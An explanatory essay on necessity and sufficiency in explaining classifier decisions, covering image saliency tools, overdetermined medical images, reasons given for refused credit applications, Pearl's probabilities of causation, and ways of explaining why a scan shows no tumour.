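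Other researchers have also found these measures unreliable. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, reports that insertion, deletion and similar measures often rank tools differently. It also describes Fake-CAM, a "bizarrely incorrect" method that can beat leading tools on existing measures.

Despite these problems, a but-for test is necessary to find out what the label depends on. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening give an example in which ResNet50 labels a photograph of a tennis player "racket". Three regions are each enough for this label. Two contain part of the racket, but the third is part of the player's shorts, and the network is slightly more confident about the shorts (0.25) than about the other two (around 0.23). The sufficiency test exposes an error in what the network has learned, but it does not show that the shorts affected the label of this photograph, because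 the racket may have been enough without them. Testing whether they did requires masking the shorts and leaving the racket visible.

Likewise, the starfish's deletion score of 0.32 correctly indicates that the label stays the same when a large part of the evidence is removed. Someone who wants to know whether a sticker over one arm would change the label needs this information, which the high insertion score does not provide.

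*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion for a different reason. Masking a few patches leaves an image close to the original, while insertion starts from a black image far from it. This advantage applies mainly to the start of the deletion curve, because deletion also ends with a fully masked image. The paper also expects deletion to favour sharply focused maps and insertion to favour diffuse ones. ReX's results show the opposite. Its sets are the most concentrated and score best on insertion, while the more diffuse GradientShap scores best on deletion.

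It is therefore better to keep both tests and report their scores separately. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines them into a single number by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score. In the 100-pixel example, both orders get 0.79, even though one is best for sufficiency and the other for necessity. The paper also uses the Minimal Deletion Set, the smallest alteration that changes the predicted class. This measure is closer to the but-for test because it depends on a change of label rather than on confidence averaged over sets of all sizes.

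Researchers who explain text classifiers face the same choice. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare two measures of how a selected group of words affects the model's score. "Sufficiency" is the drop in the score when only those words are kept, and "comprehensiveness" is the drop when they are deleted. They show that the measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and argue that researchers must justify their choice of measure by the explanation's purpose.

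*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) states that an explanation should show all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. This requirement seems to avoid the choice, but whether a region of the starfish photograph influences the output depends on the test. Each of the four regions can produce the label alone, while masking any one of them may have little effect.

### How common are several sufficient regions?

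Chockler, Kelly and Kroening built MultEX to look for several sufficient regions in the same image. It starts from ReX's map and places a small circular window at a random position. If the pixels inside the window don't yield the label, it enlarges the window and then moves it towards higher scores. Once it finds a sufficient region, it removes unnecessary pixels. The researchers ran it on about 3,900 photographs from ImageNet and did not allow the regions to overlap. The table shows the share of photographs with at least two regions, calculated from their counts. ConvNeXt is a newer network that borrows design ideas from transformers.

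| Network | Each region yields the label | Each region also keeps at least 90% of the original confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 92% | 48% |
| ConvNeXt | 98% | 13% |
| Vision transformer | 31% | 5% |

On ResNet50, 47% of the photographs had four or more regions that yielded the label, so the starfish is not unusual. But this share depends heavily on the network and on what counts as sufficient. For ConvNeXt, most of the additional regions no longer count as sufficient if they must keep 90% of the original confidence.

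The number of regions found also depends on the search method. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier tool that divides each image into a grid of 49 patches and looks for minimal sets of patches that keep at least 90% of the classifier's confidence. On the same photographs and with ResNet50, it found two or more separate regions in 30% of cases, compared with 48% for MultEX. Neither search is exhaustive, so both may have missed some regions.

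Shitole and colleagues originally tested their tool on VGG, an older network, and reported an average of about two separate regions per image, but their tables conflict. In one table, the average is 1.87 and the most common number is two, while in another, 79% of images have only one region. Their finding about region size does not depend on this count. For 80% of the images, 10 or fewer of the 49 patches were enough.

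*Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) used the same approach to compare 13 networks on 5,000 photographs. ResNet50 averaged 6.8 minimal sufficient sets per image, while LeViT, a transformer trained to imitate an older type of network, averaged 12.6. These counts are higher than those for separate regions because the sets can overlap.

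Jiang and colleagues also removed patches from each sufficient set and counted how many of the smaller sets kept at least half of the original confidence. ResNet50 had about 300 such sets per image, and Swin-T, a transformer, had about 7,300. They call networks like ResNet50 "disjunctive" because several small groups of patches can each produce a confident label, as in a rule with "or". They call networks like Swin-T "compositional" because each patch adds some confidence and losing one lowers it only slightly, as in a weighted sum.

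Much of the difference comes from the normalization method, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a manageable range. When the researchers used ResNet50's method, batch normalization, in variants of ConvNeXt and Swin-T, the number of smaller sets that kept half of the confidence fell by almost 80%. Networks that recognise the same objects about equally well can therefore differ in how much a label depends on particular patches.

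Overdetermination also occurs in medical images. In *Contrastive counterfactual visual explanations with overdetermination*, White, Ngan and colleagues (2023) studied a classifier that detects fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. They used a neural network to generate a healthy version of each X-ray and exchanged segments between the two versions. They called an X-ray overdetermined if at least two of its segments were each enough to raise the probability of disease above 99% when inserted into the healthy version. Of the 95 X-rays in the test set, 17% were overdetermined.

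The researchers also counted how many segments they had to replace with healthy tissue to change the label to "healthy". One was enough for 17% of the X-rays, but 30% needed two, 24% needed three and another 24% needed four. The two groups of 17% should contain different X-rays, because if two segments are each enough for the diseased label, replacing only one leaves the other in place.

White and colleagues identified the sufficient segments from an equation fitted to the classifier's results on the mixed images, not by testing the segments directly, so the 17% depends on how well the equation fits. They point out that LIME and KernelShap cannot represent overdetermination, because both approximate the probability by adding up the segments' contributions. If each of two segments alone gives a probability of 0.99, the sum for both is almost 2, an impossible probability. White and colleagues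 instead use a curve that levels off near 1.

Knowing about several regions can help people predict what a classifier will do. Shitole and colleagues showed 60 students two partly masked versions of a photograph and asked which one the classifier would give more confidence for the original label. One group saw a diagram with up to three sufficient sets of patches and the drop in confidence as patches were removed from each. That group averaged 8.6 correct answers out of 10, while groups that saw a single map from Grad-CAM or a similar tool averaged 5.3 and 5.4, barely better than guessing. Another group that saw the sufficient sets but not the effects of removing patches scored significantly lower than the group that saw the complete diagram.

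## Income and credit decisions

Suppose a bank refuses a loan to anyone who earns less than $30,000 a year, and also to anyone who has missed a payment in the past 12 months. One applicant earns $24,000 and has missed a payment in that period. Either fact alone is enough for a refusal, but neither is a but-for cause, because the bank would still refuse if only one of them were different. The minimal sufficient sets are {income} and {missed payment}, and the only minimal but-for set contains both.

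An applicant who wants the loan needs the but-for set, because it lists everything that must change together to reverse the refusal. A letter that cited only the low income would be true, but the applicant might find a better-paid job, apply again and be refused again. If the letter listed both sufficient sets, the applicant could infer that both problems need fixing.

The but-for test can mislead an auditor who is looking for discrimination. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical "Old Boys' Club Bank" that refuses all women and checks the credit of men. Alice has bad credit, and the bank refuses her. Her gender guaranteed the refusal, but it is not a but-for cause because the bank would also have refused a man with bad credit. At another bank, being a woman might only lower an applicant's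 score by a few points. Her gender could then be a but-for cause without being sufficient alone. The auditor can cover both situations by asking whether gender belongs to any minimal sufficient set or, equivalently, to any minimal but-for set.

Alice's bad credit passes this test too, since it also guarantees a refusal. Urbaniak and colleagues argue that only her gender caused the refusal, because the bank never looked at her credit. Halpern's definition gives this result if the model includes a variable for failing a credit check. Alice did not fail one, and if we hold that fact fixed and change her gender to male, she gets the loan. This is another case of preemption, which we cannot detect with a flat model of the bank's decisions.

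### What refused applicants can change

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused applicants the "principal reasons" for the refusal. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) describes three purposes of these notices: revealing discrimination, exposing errors in the applicant's file and showing how to get approval. Lenders often list the features that score highest under LIME or SHAP. LIME makes altered copies of an application, runs the model on them and fits a weighted sum of the features to the results. The weights are the scores. SHAP replaces features with values from other applications and scores each feature by how much restoring its original value changes the output, averaged over every order in which the features can be restored.

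Cheon and colleagues counted how many refused applicants could get approval by changing one feature. They excluded impossible changes, such as a decrease in age. The table shows their results for logistic regression, a linear classifier, on three lending datasets.

| Data | One change is enough | Two or more changes needed | No possible change works |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity credit | 41.0% | 36.8% | 22.2% |
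| German-Credit | 74.2% | 18.3% | 7.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 72.4% | 12.0% | 15.6% |

The applicants in the last column have no but-for set made up only of features they can change, so the features they cannot change guarantee the refusal. In one of the paper's examples, a model refuses everyone aged 60 or over, as well as younger people with less than $60,000 in savings. An older applicant with low savings has two sufficient grounds for refusal, age and savings, and can change only the savings.

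On the FICO data, 41.0% of refused applicants had a feature that could secure approval if changed on its own. SHAP's top four features included one for 22.7% of refused applicants, and LIME's did for 7.3%, which is about 55% and 18% of those who had such a feature. On German-Credit, SHAP's top four never included one. Leaving out features that nobody can change raised SHAP's figure there to 34.9%, so the original result was partly due to unchangeable features in its top four.

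Even a letter that names a but-for cause may give poor advice if it does not specify the change. One applicant earned $4,100 a month and could get approval only by earning at least $581 less. Another was using 99% of the available credit and could get approval by reducing that to 66% but not to 55%.

### LIME and SHAP under both tests

Mothilal and colleagues had already applied both tests to LIME and SHAP in 2021. They used 200 test cases from each of three datasets:

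- **Adult-Income** has eight features from the 1994 US census, and the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000.
- **LendingClub** has eight features of loans made between 2007 and 2011, and the model predicts whether the borrower will repay.
- **German-Credit** has 20 features, and the model predicts whether a person is a good credit risk.

For each case, they took the features that LIME or SHAP ranked first, second and third. They then used two tools that search for altered inputs with the opposite label. One, based on a method by Wachter and colleagues, looks for an input close to the original. The other, DiCE, looks for several inputs that also differ from each other. The researchers asked for between one and eight alternatives per case and calculated two scores:

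- **Necessity** is the share of the requested alternatives that the tool finds when it may change only the chosen feature.
- **Sufficiency** is the fall in the tool's success rate when it may change everything except the chosen feature, compared with when it may change everything.

The top features scored low on both necessity and sufficiency. In German-Credit, none had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%, whereas changing the 17 features outside the top three almost always produced the opposite label. The pattern in Adult-Income was similar but weaker. Sufficiency was close to zero in both datasets, because the tools produced the opposite label just as often without changing the top feature.

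The dominant feature in LendingClub is the loan grade, which the company assigns on a seven-level scale using credit scores and other information. LIME ranked it first in 98% of cases and SHAP in 73%. Changing LIME's top feature was almost always enough to produce one alternative, but the sufficiency of the top feature stayed below 20% with DiCE.

### Are these low scores surprising?

A single feature is sufficient only if no combination of the others can outweigh it, which is unlikely when many features matter. In the 6–5 vote, for example, no single vote is sufficient, so no ranking of the voters could put a sufficient one first. The necessity comparison in German-Credit is uneven for a similar reason. It compares one feature with 17, and a but-for set remains a but-for set when more features are added.

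Mothilal and colleagues also tested the top three features together. Changing all three raised the necessity scores, though not to 100% when they asked for more than one alternative. Keeping all three fixed gave similarly low sufficiency scores. The problem therefore also affects sets of three features, but three may still be too few. A fairer test would compare these features with the best possible set of three. In the census experiment by Biradar and colleagues, the best three features were usually sufficient, although the classifier was a small decision tree.

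The scores also depend on how many alternatives the researchers request. We can see this in the linear rule from the section on weighted votes, 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ ≥ 0.5. For the input 111, only one alternative changes x₁ alone (011), and only one keeps x₁ but has the label 0 (100). There are five inputs with the label 0 in total. A perfect search tool would give x₁ these scores:

| Alternatives requested | Necessity of x₁ | Sufficiency of x₁ |
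|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

x₁ is a but-for cause in every row, and its beta is always 3/4. If the researchers request eight different alternatives, the necessity of a two-valued feature can be at most 1/8, and that of the seven-level loan grade at most 6/8. This limit explains at least some of the fall in the grade's necessity as the researchers requested more alternatives.

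Sufficiency scores also depend on the search tool. Wachter's method often failed to find several different alternatives for LendingClub loans without changing the top feature, which raised that feature's score. Such a failure does not prove that no alternative exists, but finding even one input that keeps the feature and has the opposite label proves that the feature is not sufficient. The scores near zero in German-Credit and Adult-Income are therefore good evidence that the top features were not strictly sufficient, but little evidence of how often those features would preserve the label.

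### Ranked 13th and 18th, or first and second

Mothilal and colleagues also used the search tools to rank features by counting how often each one changed in the alternatives. In 98% of German-Credit cases, the top two features under DiCE were the number of existing loans at the bank and the number of people the applicant had to support, yet LIME ranked these features 13th and 18th on average. Wachter's method ranked the credit amount first, while LIME ranked it 16th.

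The researchers see such differences as a sign that the tools complement each other, with LIME and SHAP focusing on sufficiency and the search tools on necessity. However, a search tool may change a feature unnecessarily. Their appendix includes a model that returns 1 if 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ ≥ 0.5, where both features can take any value from 0 to 1. When both are 1, lowering either one far enough changes the label. But DiCE changed x₁ in 97.5% of its alternatives and x₂ in 96.7%, so it must have changed both in at least 94%. The high scores in German-Credit may likewise reflect many unnecessary changes, especially as DiCE is designed to produce varied alternatives.

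### Newer tests of the same kind

An experiment on credit approval found a feature that came much closer to being sufficient. *GradCFA* (Sanderson, Mao and Woo, 2025) presents another search tool and tests it on 690 applications with 14 features. When the tool could change every feature, the model's average probability of the desired decision was 0.78 across the alternatives. When the tool had to keep the applicant's record of prior default, the average fell to 0.37, and the tool found no valid alternative before reaching its limit on attempts. Keeping the level of debt instead had almost no effect (0.77).

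SHAP also ranked prior default first, so its top feature can be close to sufficient, though again a failed search does not prove this. It is also unclear what the feature's values mean. In the paper's example of a refused applicant, all five alternatives change prior default from 0 to 1, which seems to imply that defaulting helps people get credit. Sanderson and colleagues suspect an inconsistency in the model or an interaction between features, but the data may use 1 to mean "no default".

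In *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability*, Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) revised the scores and applied them to classifiers that predict whether a site contains oil or gas. They avoided search tools. To measure necessity, they tried many values of one feature and counted how often the label changed. To measure sufficiency, they copied a feature's value from one case into cases with the opposite label and counted how many of those cases changed label.

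In two of Chowdhury and colleagues' four classifiers, the features that LIME and SHAP ranked second were more necessary than those ranked first. SHAP's ranking matched the order of sufficiency in all four. However, the necessity and sufficiency scores were averages over many cases, not scores for the case that LIME or SHAP was explaining. The results therefore show that SHAP favours features that are often sufficient, but not that its top feature was sufficient for a particular prediction.

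The choice between LIME and SHAP can also determine which feature researchers test. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compares them on a credit-risk model with 17 features. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features but ordered them differently, and LIME's top feature, owning a home outright, ranked 11th under SHAP. For the typical applicant, it took six features to account for 80% of the total SHAP score. This is another reason not to expect one feature to guarantee the label, although SHAP scores don't measure sufficiency.

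### Pearl's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Judea Pearl's definitions replace the yes-or-no tests with probabilities. Let x mean that an applicant has missed a payment and x′ that they have not, and let y mean refusal and y′ approval. Writing yₓ for "the bank would refuse if x were true", and so on, the three probabilities are:

- **Probability of necessity:** PN = P(y′ₓ′ | x, y). Among refused applicants who missed a payment, this is the share who would have got the loan if they had not missed one.
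- **Probability of sufficiency:** PS = P(yₓ | x′, y′). Among approved applicants with no missed payments, this is the share whom the bank would have refused if they had missed one.
- **Probability of necessity and sufficiency:** PNS = P(yₓ, y′ₓ′). This is the share of all applicants for whom the missed payment would decide the result.

Suppose that, at the bank with two grounds for refusal, half of the applicants have a low income, half have missed a payment, and the two are unrelated. For a missed payment, the probability of necessity (PN) is 1/2, because half of the applicants who missed a payment would have been refused for their income anyway. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is 1, because a missed payment always leads to refusal. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is 1/2, because a missed payment changes the decision only for the half of applicants whose income is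 high enough.

PN equals alpha when only but-for causes count. Unlike beta, PS leaves out cases that already have the outcome, so it is less affected by how common the outcome is. For the first pixel in the parity example, PS is about 0.53, while beta is 0.9.

These figures describe a population, but we can also apply the definitions only to people who share the applicant's other features. For the applicant with both problems, the PN of the missed payment is then 0, because the low income would have led to refusal anyway. Its PS is undefined, because PS is calculated over approved applicants with no missed payment, and the bank never approves anyone with a low income. Pearl's PS therefore cannot show that the missed payment was enough for refusal in this applicant's case.

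Urbaniak and colleagues found a related problem in a probabilistic version of the Alice's bank example. The bank checks the credit of 20% of women and 90% of men, and refuses everyone it does not check. It approves 5% of the men who fail the check and 90% of the women who pass. If Alice had been a man with bad credit, her chance of approval would have been 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. If she had been a woman with good credit, it would have been 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The PN is therefore 0.045 for her gender and 0.18 for her credit, and each PNS equals the corresponding PN.

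Urbaniak and colleagues object that this ranks credit above gender, although the bank probably never checked Alice's credit. The ranking would mislead an auditor who wanted to know which rule led to the refusal. But it is correct advice for Alice, because good credit would improve her chances more than being a man with bad credit would.

The paper's score, *probabilistic causal impact*, combines the two tests and averages them over many choices of which other variables to keep at their actual values. Some of these choices preserve the fact that Alice did not fail a credit check, and her gender then ranks first. Averaging over samples is also faster than searching for exact actual causes. With an hour of computing time, the exact search failed at 17 variables, while the new method was still right 85% of the time with 89 variables. However, the new method requires a causal model of how the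 bank reaches its decisions, which an outside auditor may not have.

### From single features to sets

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, apply similar probabilities to sets of features. They use the term *factor* for any condition that a case can meet, such as "has a low income and has missed a payment". For a factor c and a label y, they define:

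- PS(c, y) = P(the label is y | c is true)
- PN(c, y) = P(c is true | the label is y)

At the bank with two grounds for refusal, the missed payment has a PS of 1 under both Pearl's definition and that of Watson and colleagues. Its PN is 1/2 under Pearl's definition, which measures how many of the refused applicants with a missed payment would have been approved without it. Watson and colleagues' PN is the share of all refused applicants who have the factor. Three of the four equally common kinds of applicant are refused, and two of those three have missed a payment, so this PN is 2/3.

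The LENS algorithm finds every minimal factor whose probability of sufficiency (PS) reaches a chosen threshold. It then calculates what share of the cases with the label these factors cover together. For the bank, it would list the low income and the missed payment separately, and together they cover all the refusals. An auditor would then know that the bank has no other grounds for refusal among these applicants.

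LENS can also search in the opposite direction, by copying values from approved applicants into the refused application. For the applicant with two problems, the only minimal set that secures approval is income and missed payments together. A minimal but-for set is therefore a sufficient set for the opposite label, as in the earlier comparison of a photograph with a blank image.

For a fairer test of SHAP on German-Credit, Watson and colleagues compared its top features with the best set of the same size that LENS could find, for sizes from one to nine. Averaged over 50 cases, the LENS sets had a higher PS at every size. LENS had an advantage because it chose its sets by PS, but the result shows that set size does not fully explain SHAP's low sufficiency.

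SHAP favours neither sufficient causes nor but-for causes. Watson and colleagues point out that it relies on a measure of sufficiency, since it averages how much each feature adds to the sufficiency of a set. But starting from the complete application and replacing its features one at a time gives the same average scores, as with the Shapley-Shubik index for voters.

"Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency: Unifying Theory and Practice" compares LENS with DiCE on 50 people from the Adult-Income dataset. DiCE may list several changes to the same features, such as being 91 and retired or being 44 and a teacher. LENS reports age and occupation once, with the smallest change that alters the classifier's output. For most of the 50 people, LENS found smaller changes than DiCE.

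The list of useful changes can differ when features affect each other. For a 23-year-old man whom a model classed as a bad credit risk, LENS listed changes such as getting a highly skilled job. When Watson and colleagues added assumed causal links between the features, the smallest change on the list was turning 24. They set the PS threshold to 0 in this example, so a change could be listed even if it rarely changed the model's decision.

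LENS tests every possible set of features, which is practical for a loan application with ten features but not for a photograph. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) reports that researchers have since applied the same ideas to words in a text and parts of a network. Its method looks for ranges of values instead of individual features. Ranges suit loan decisions because an applicant with an income of $24,000 needs to know that any income below $30,000 leads to a refusal.

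## Explaining the absence of a tumour

Suppose a classifier divides a brain scan into three regions. It returns "tumour" if at least one region looks suspicious and "no tumour" if all three look clear. The rule is the same as in the three-voter election, with suspicious regions in place of votes, so a clear scan corresponds to an election in which everyone abstains.

| Scan | Label | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal but-for sets |
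|---|---|---|---|
| All three regions suspicious | tumour | {1}; {2}; {3} | {1, 2, 3} |
| Only region 1 suspicious | tumour | {1} | {1} |
| All three regions clear | no tumour | {1, 2, 3} | {1}; {2}; {3} |

The first and last rows have the same sets in opposite columns because negation turns an "or" into an "and". If S₁, S₂ and S₃ each mean that a different region is suspicious, the label "tumour" requires S₁ ∨ S₂ ∨ S₃, and negating this gives ¬S₁ ∧ ¬S₂ ∧ ¬S₃.

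With 100 regions, the sufficient set for "no tumour" would have 100 members, and there would be 100 but-for causes. Both answers would be correct, but neither would single out any part of the scan.

### Why ranking the pixels fails

Chockler and Halpern wrote in 2024 that no existing tool could explain an absence. They had in mind tools that start by ranking the pixels, and they saw no reason to rank one pixel above another because a brain tumour can appear anywhere.

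Masking causes a more basic problem, because a completely black image contains no tumour and the classifier will probably label it "no tumour". The only explanation is then the empty set of pixels. If every partly masked version of the scan also gets this label, ReX will give all four of its rectangles the same score, stop after the first split and return no pixels. Masking doesn't reveal the but-for causes either, because blacking out a clear region doesn't make it look suspicious.

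A diseased scan would be a better stand-in, and Kelly and Chockler's definitions allow it. If the stand-in has a tumour only in region 1, pasting in region 1 of the healthy scan restores the label "no tumour", so {1} is the minimal sufficient set. If the tumour is only in region 2, the set is {2}. A set that has to work for both of these stand-ins, and for a third with a tumour in region 3, must contain all three regions. The lack of a ranking doesn't affect the result here, since any order leads to the same set, but it matters when a few well-placed pixels would be enough.

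### A net of dark pixels

Chockler and Halpern suggest that knowledge about tumours can simplify the explanation. If we know how small a tumour can be, we can point to a "net" of pixels that cannot belong to one, spaced so closely that no tumour fits between them.

Suppose a classifier is given a row of 12 dark pixels and returns "tumour" whenever at least three neighbouring pixels are bright. The minimal but-for sets are the ten groups of three neighbouring pixels, because brightening any one of these groups would create the smallest possible tumour. By the hitting-set duality, a sufficient set must include at least one pixel from each group, so the pixels in a minimal sufficient set are spread across the row. One of the smallest such sets contains pixels 3, 6, 9 and 12.

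Adding pixels from left to right would guarantee the label only after ten pixels, because the first nine leave room for a tumour at the end of the row. How useful a pixel is depends on which others are already in the set, and a fixed ranking cannot take this into account. Pixel 4, for example, belongs to three of the ten groups, but adding it blocks only one more group if pixel 3 is already in the set.

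An explanation of absence has to include pixels from every part of the brain, but not every pixel. If every tumour in a 224 by 224 pixel image fills a square of at least 16 by 16, a net needs only 196 pixels, or 0.4% of the image.

However, this guarantee depends on a simple rule that a neural network may not follow. The network might still classify a large bright patch with one dark pixel in it as a tumour, or do the same for a pattern smaller than any real tumour. The net therefore explains why the patient has no tumour, not why the classifier gave that label.

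Chockler and Halpern's other example has the same weakness. They suggest that an explanation of why a seascape contains no cat can ignore the water, because cats are not marine animals, but a classifier could still mistake a wave for a cat.

### When almost every scan is clear

Chockler and Halpern's general treatment keeps Halpern's definition of explanation and relies on a measure of goodness, (α, β). To explain "no tumour", a set of pixel values must usually produce that label when imposed on other scans (β). At least one of its pixels must also usually belong to a minimal set of pixels that, if changed, would change the label to "tumour" (α).

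They point out that this goes wrong when tumours are rare. Fewer than 1% of people develop a brain tumour in their lifetime. Suppose a pixel is dark in a clear scan but was bright in another patient's scan, where it was part of an explanation of "tumour". If we set this pixel to dark in a random scan, the label will almost certainly be "no tumour", because almost all scans have that label, so β is high. α is high too, because brightening this pixel together with certain others would typically produce the label "tumour". One dark pixel then qualifies as an explanation, although it gives hardly any reason to believe that the brain is healthy.

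α does exclude pixels that can never affect the label, such as those in an empty corner of the scan. β does not exclude even these.

As remedies, Chockler and Halpern propose taking the probabilities from patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour and setting both α and β very close to 1. With both changes, they expect an explanation to include pixels from all the most likely tumour sites.

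We can test this with the three-region rule. We assume that each tumour affects one region and is equally likely to affect any of the three. The table shows β for different numbers of clear regions when 1% of scans show a tumour and when 30% do.

| Regions set to clear | β with tumours in 1% of scans | β with tumours in 30% of scans | Share of tumours ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.990 | 0.70 | 0 |
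| one | 0.993 | 0.80 | 1/3 |
| two | 0.997 | 0.90 | 2/3 |
| three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If 1% of scans show a tumour, we can reach a β of 0.99 without setting any region to clear, but if 30% do, we have to set all three regions to clear to reach the same threshold. The remedies therefore work in this example, and they would also exclude the single dark pixel. α doesn't help us choose between the regions, because each is a but-for cause in every clear scan and so has an α of 1.

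But how close to 1 the threshold must be depends on how common tumours are. If only one scan in 1,000 showed a tumour, an empty explanation would meet even a threshold of 0.999.

The last column avoids this problem by dividing the increase in β above its starting value by the largest possible increase. One region therefore gives (0.80 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70) = 1/3 in both populations. A threshold for this share would handle rare labels without requiring a special choice of patients, but it would still depend on where tumours tend to occur.

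### What the choice of contexts assumes

Using scans from patients suspected of having a tumour makes the explanation depend on whom doctors send for scanning. Two hospitals with different referral rules could get different explanations for the same scan and the same classifier. Available datasets may not match either hospital's patients. All 110 patients in the brain scan dataset that Kelly and colleagues used for their 2026 study had a low-grade glioma, a type of brain tumour. The tumour-free images in such a dataset are slices that miss the tumour, so they also come from people who are ill.

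Chockler and Halpern also suggest lowering β to focus an explanation on the most suspicious regions. They expect this to select the smallest set of regions whose total probability is at least β. This would be a better description if β were the share of tumours ruled out. If 30% of scans show a tumour, the empty set already has a β of 0.70, so any lower threshold selects no regions. Suppose 60% of tumours occur in region 1, 30% in region 2 and 10% in region 3. To select region 1 by ruling out 60% of tumours, we would need a β of 0.88.

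Even then, the method would select the region where tumours are most common among all patients. Chockler and Halpern compare their explanations to those of a radiologist, who might point to the most suspicious part of a scan and explain why it is not a tumour. But the radiologist looks for what seems unusual in this patient, which may be in region 3.

Their other suggestion, which comes closer to this, is to consider only contexts in which all the unsuspicious regions have a neutral colour, such as white. If regions 2 and 3 are always clear, region 1 is both sufficient for "no tumour" and a but-for cause of it, as happened with the series lamp when somebody taped one switch on. The explanation is short because we have already assumed the other two regions contain no tumour. Somebody must first decide which regions are unsuspicious, and that is a large part of the diagnosis.

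This restriction is reasonable when it reflects what the person asking already knows. A doctor who has checked regions 2 and 3 may want to know only about region 1. If the tool chooses the contexts itself, it should report them. Otherwise, a doctor who sees only region 1 highlighted could wrongly conclude that a tumour elsewhere would not have changed the label.

### Changing a healthy scan until the label changes

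Kelly and colleagues looked for but-for sets instead. They consider sufficient and complete sets less informative for healthy images, because finding these sets involves masking parts of the image to locate a tumour. But they found a use for the sets of diseased images, from which they take pixel values to alter a healthy one:

1. Use ReX to find a sufficient or complete set for each image in a reference collection that the classifier labels diseased.
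2. For an image labelled healthy, find the most similar image in the collection.
3. List the different pixel values in that image's set, ignoring how they are arranged.
4. Place a small rectangle on the healthy image, at the location of the set in the diseased one. A doctor can also choose the location.
5. Shift the pixels in the rectangle step by step towards the nearest values on the list, and run the classifier after each step.
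6. If the label hasn't changed when the image reaches a distance limit, try a larger rectangle. If it has changed, smooth the edges of the altered area.

The researchers tested two existing classifiers, one for brain scans and one for photographs of skin lesions. They used every test image that the classifier labelled healthy, whether or not the label was correct, which gave 560 brain images and 277 skin images. In one example, the classifier had missed a real tumour, and a small change to the scan made it return "tumour".

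A change counted as successful only if it altered the label and kept the image within a set distance of the original. The distance measures included SSIM, which compares the structure of two images, and LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different they look to people. With complete sets, the method succeeded for 85% of the brain images at limits of 0.2 for SSIM and 0.25 for LPIPS. For the skin images, it succeeded for 67% at limits of 0.21 and 0.48.

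At these limits, the new method did better than two methods that use a separate neural network to generate the altered image. One of these changed the label of most brain scans, but its images differed greatly from the originals and closely resembled each other. On the skin images, both methods did better than the new one when the researchers allowed larger changes. Pasting in the complete set from the diseased image also did better at that point, although this could replace the whole lesion.

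The comparison favours the new method, because the new method starts with small changes and stops at the first success, while the other two aim for realistic images. The results therefore show that it is good at finding small changes. The researchers have yet to test whether clinicians find the altered images useful.

Each success identifies a but-for set for the healthy label, though the rectangle may include pixels that didn't need to change. Under the three-region rule, this set would be one of several. The location normally comes from the diseased image, so it may not be where the healthy image is closest to changing label. A failure is weak evidence that no small change exists, because the method uses only one diseased image and one location.

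### Can any tool explain an absence?

Chockler and Halpern's statement that no tool could explain the absence of a tumour no longer holds. In *Explaining Negative Classifications of AI Models in Tumor Diagnosis*, Kelly, Chockler and Blake (2025) presented nito, a tool that explains why a classifier found no tumour. Nito prepares a template in advance from the classifier and a dataset, then projects it onto each new scan. They tested it on several medical datasets with solid tumours and left other kinds of image as a possible extension.

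A template suits the three-region rule, under which every clear scan has the same explanation. But a template makes the explanation depend on the dataset, and it may show little about what is unusual in a particular scan.

The statement was arguably too broad even in 2024. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2018 method by Dhurandhar and colleagues that explains labels by missing information, although the only images it was tested on were simple pictures of digits. One of the two image-generating methods in the medical comparison dates from 2022. The statement fits tools that build sufficient sets from a ranking better than it fits tools that search for changes.

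A newer tool does select a region for a healthy scan. *Med-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2026) trains a small neural network on each image to choose which pixels to keep. The training favours small regions that preserve the label, including when random content replaces the rest of the image. It also favours regions that produce similar activity inside the classifier. For one healthy brain scan, the tool kept the outer boundary of the brain and the tissue at its centre.

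This region may be enough for the healthy label on the backgrounds used in training, but those backgrounds contain random content rather than a tumour. A better test would be to paste a tumour into the part of the brain that the tool left out. The region may also include some pixels only because they help reproduce the classifier's internal activity.

Hesse and colleagues say a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding that concept to the image lowers the neuron's activation. They trained a small network to recognise whether an image contained a green pixel. When an image had none, a standard tool for explaining the network's output highlighted pixels of other colours, which were irrelevant to the correct answer. They then used the same tool to explain the score for "no green pixel" on an image that did have one, and it marked the green pixel as evidence against that label.

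They also trained a classifier on skin images in which every benign lesion had a colourful patch beside it and no malignant lesion did. A standard correction discouraged the classifier from using the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. It then recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch, but only 17% when the researchers added one. The classifier was still using the absence of a patch as evidence of cancer.

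Correcting for absence as well raised the second figure to 43%. Much of the bias remained, because adding a patch still reduced the share of malignant lesions recognised from 88% to 43%. Hesse and colleagues conclude instead that the correction removed the bias, because average accuracy on images without patches now matched that of a classifier trained on unbiased data. Masking parts of a malignant image could not have revealed the bias, because the image has no patch to cover.
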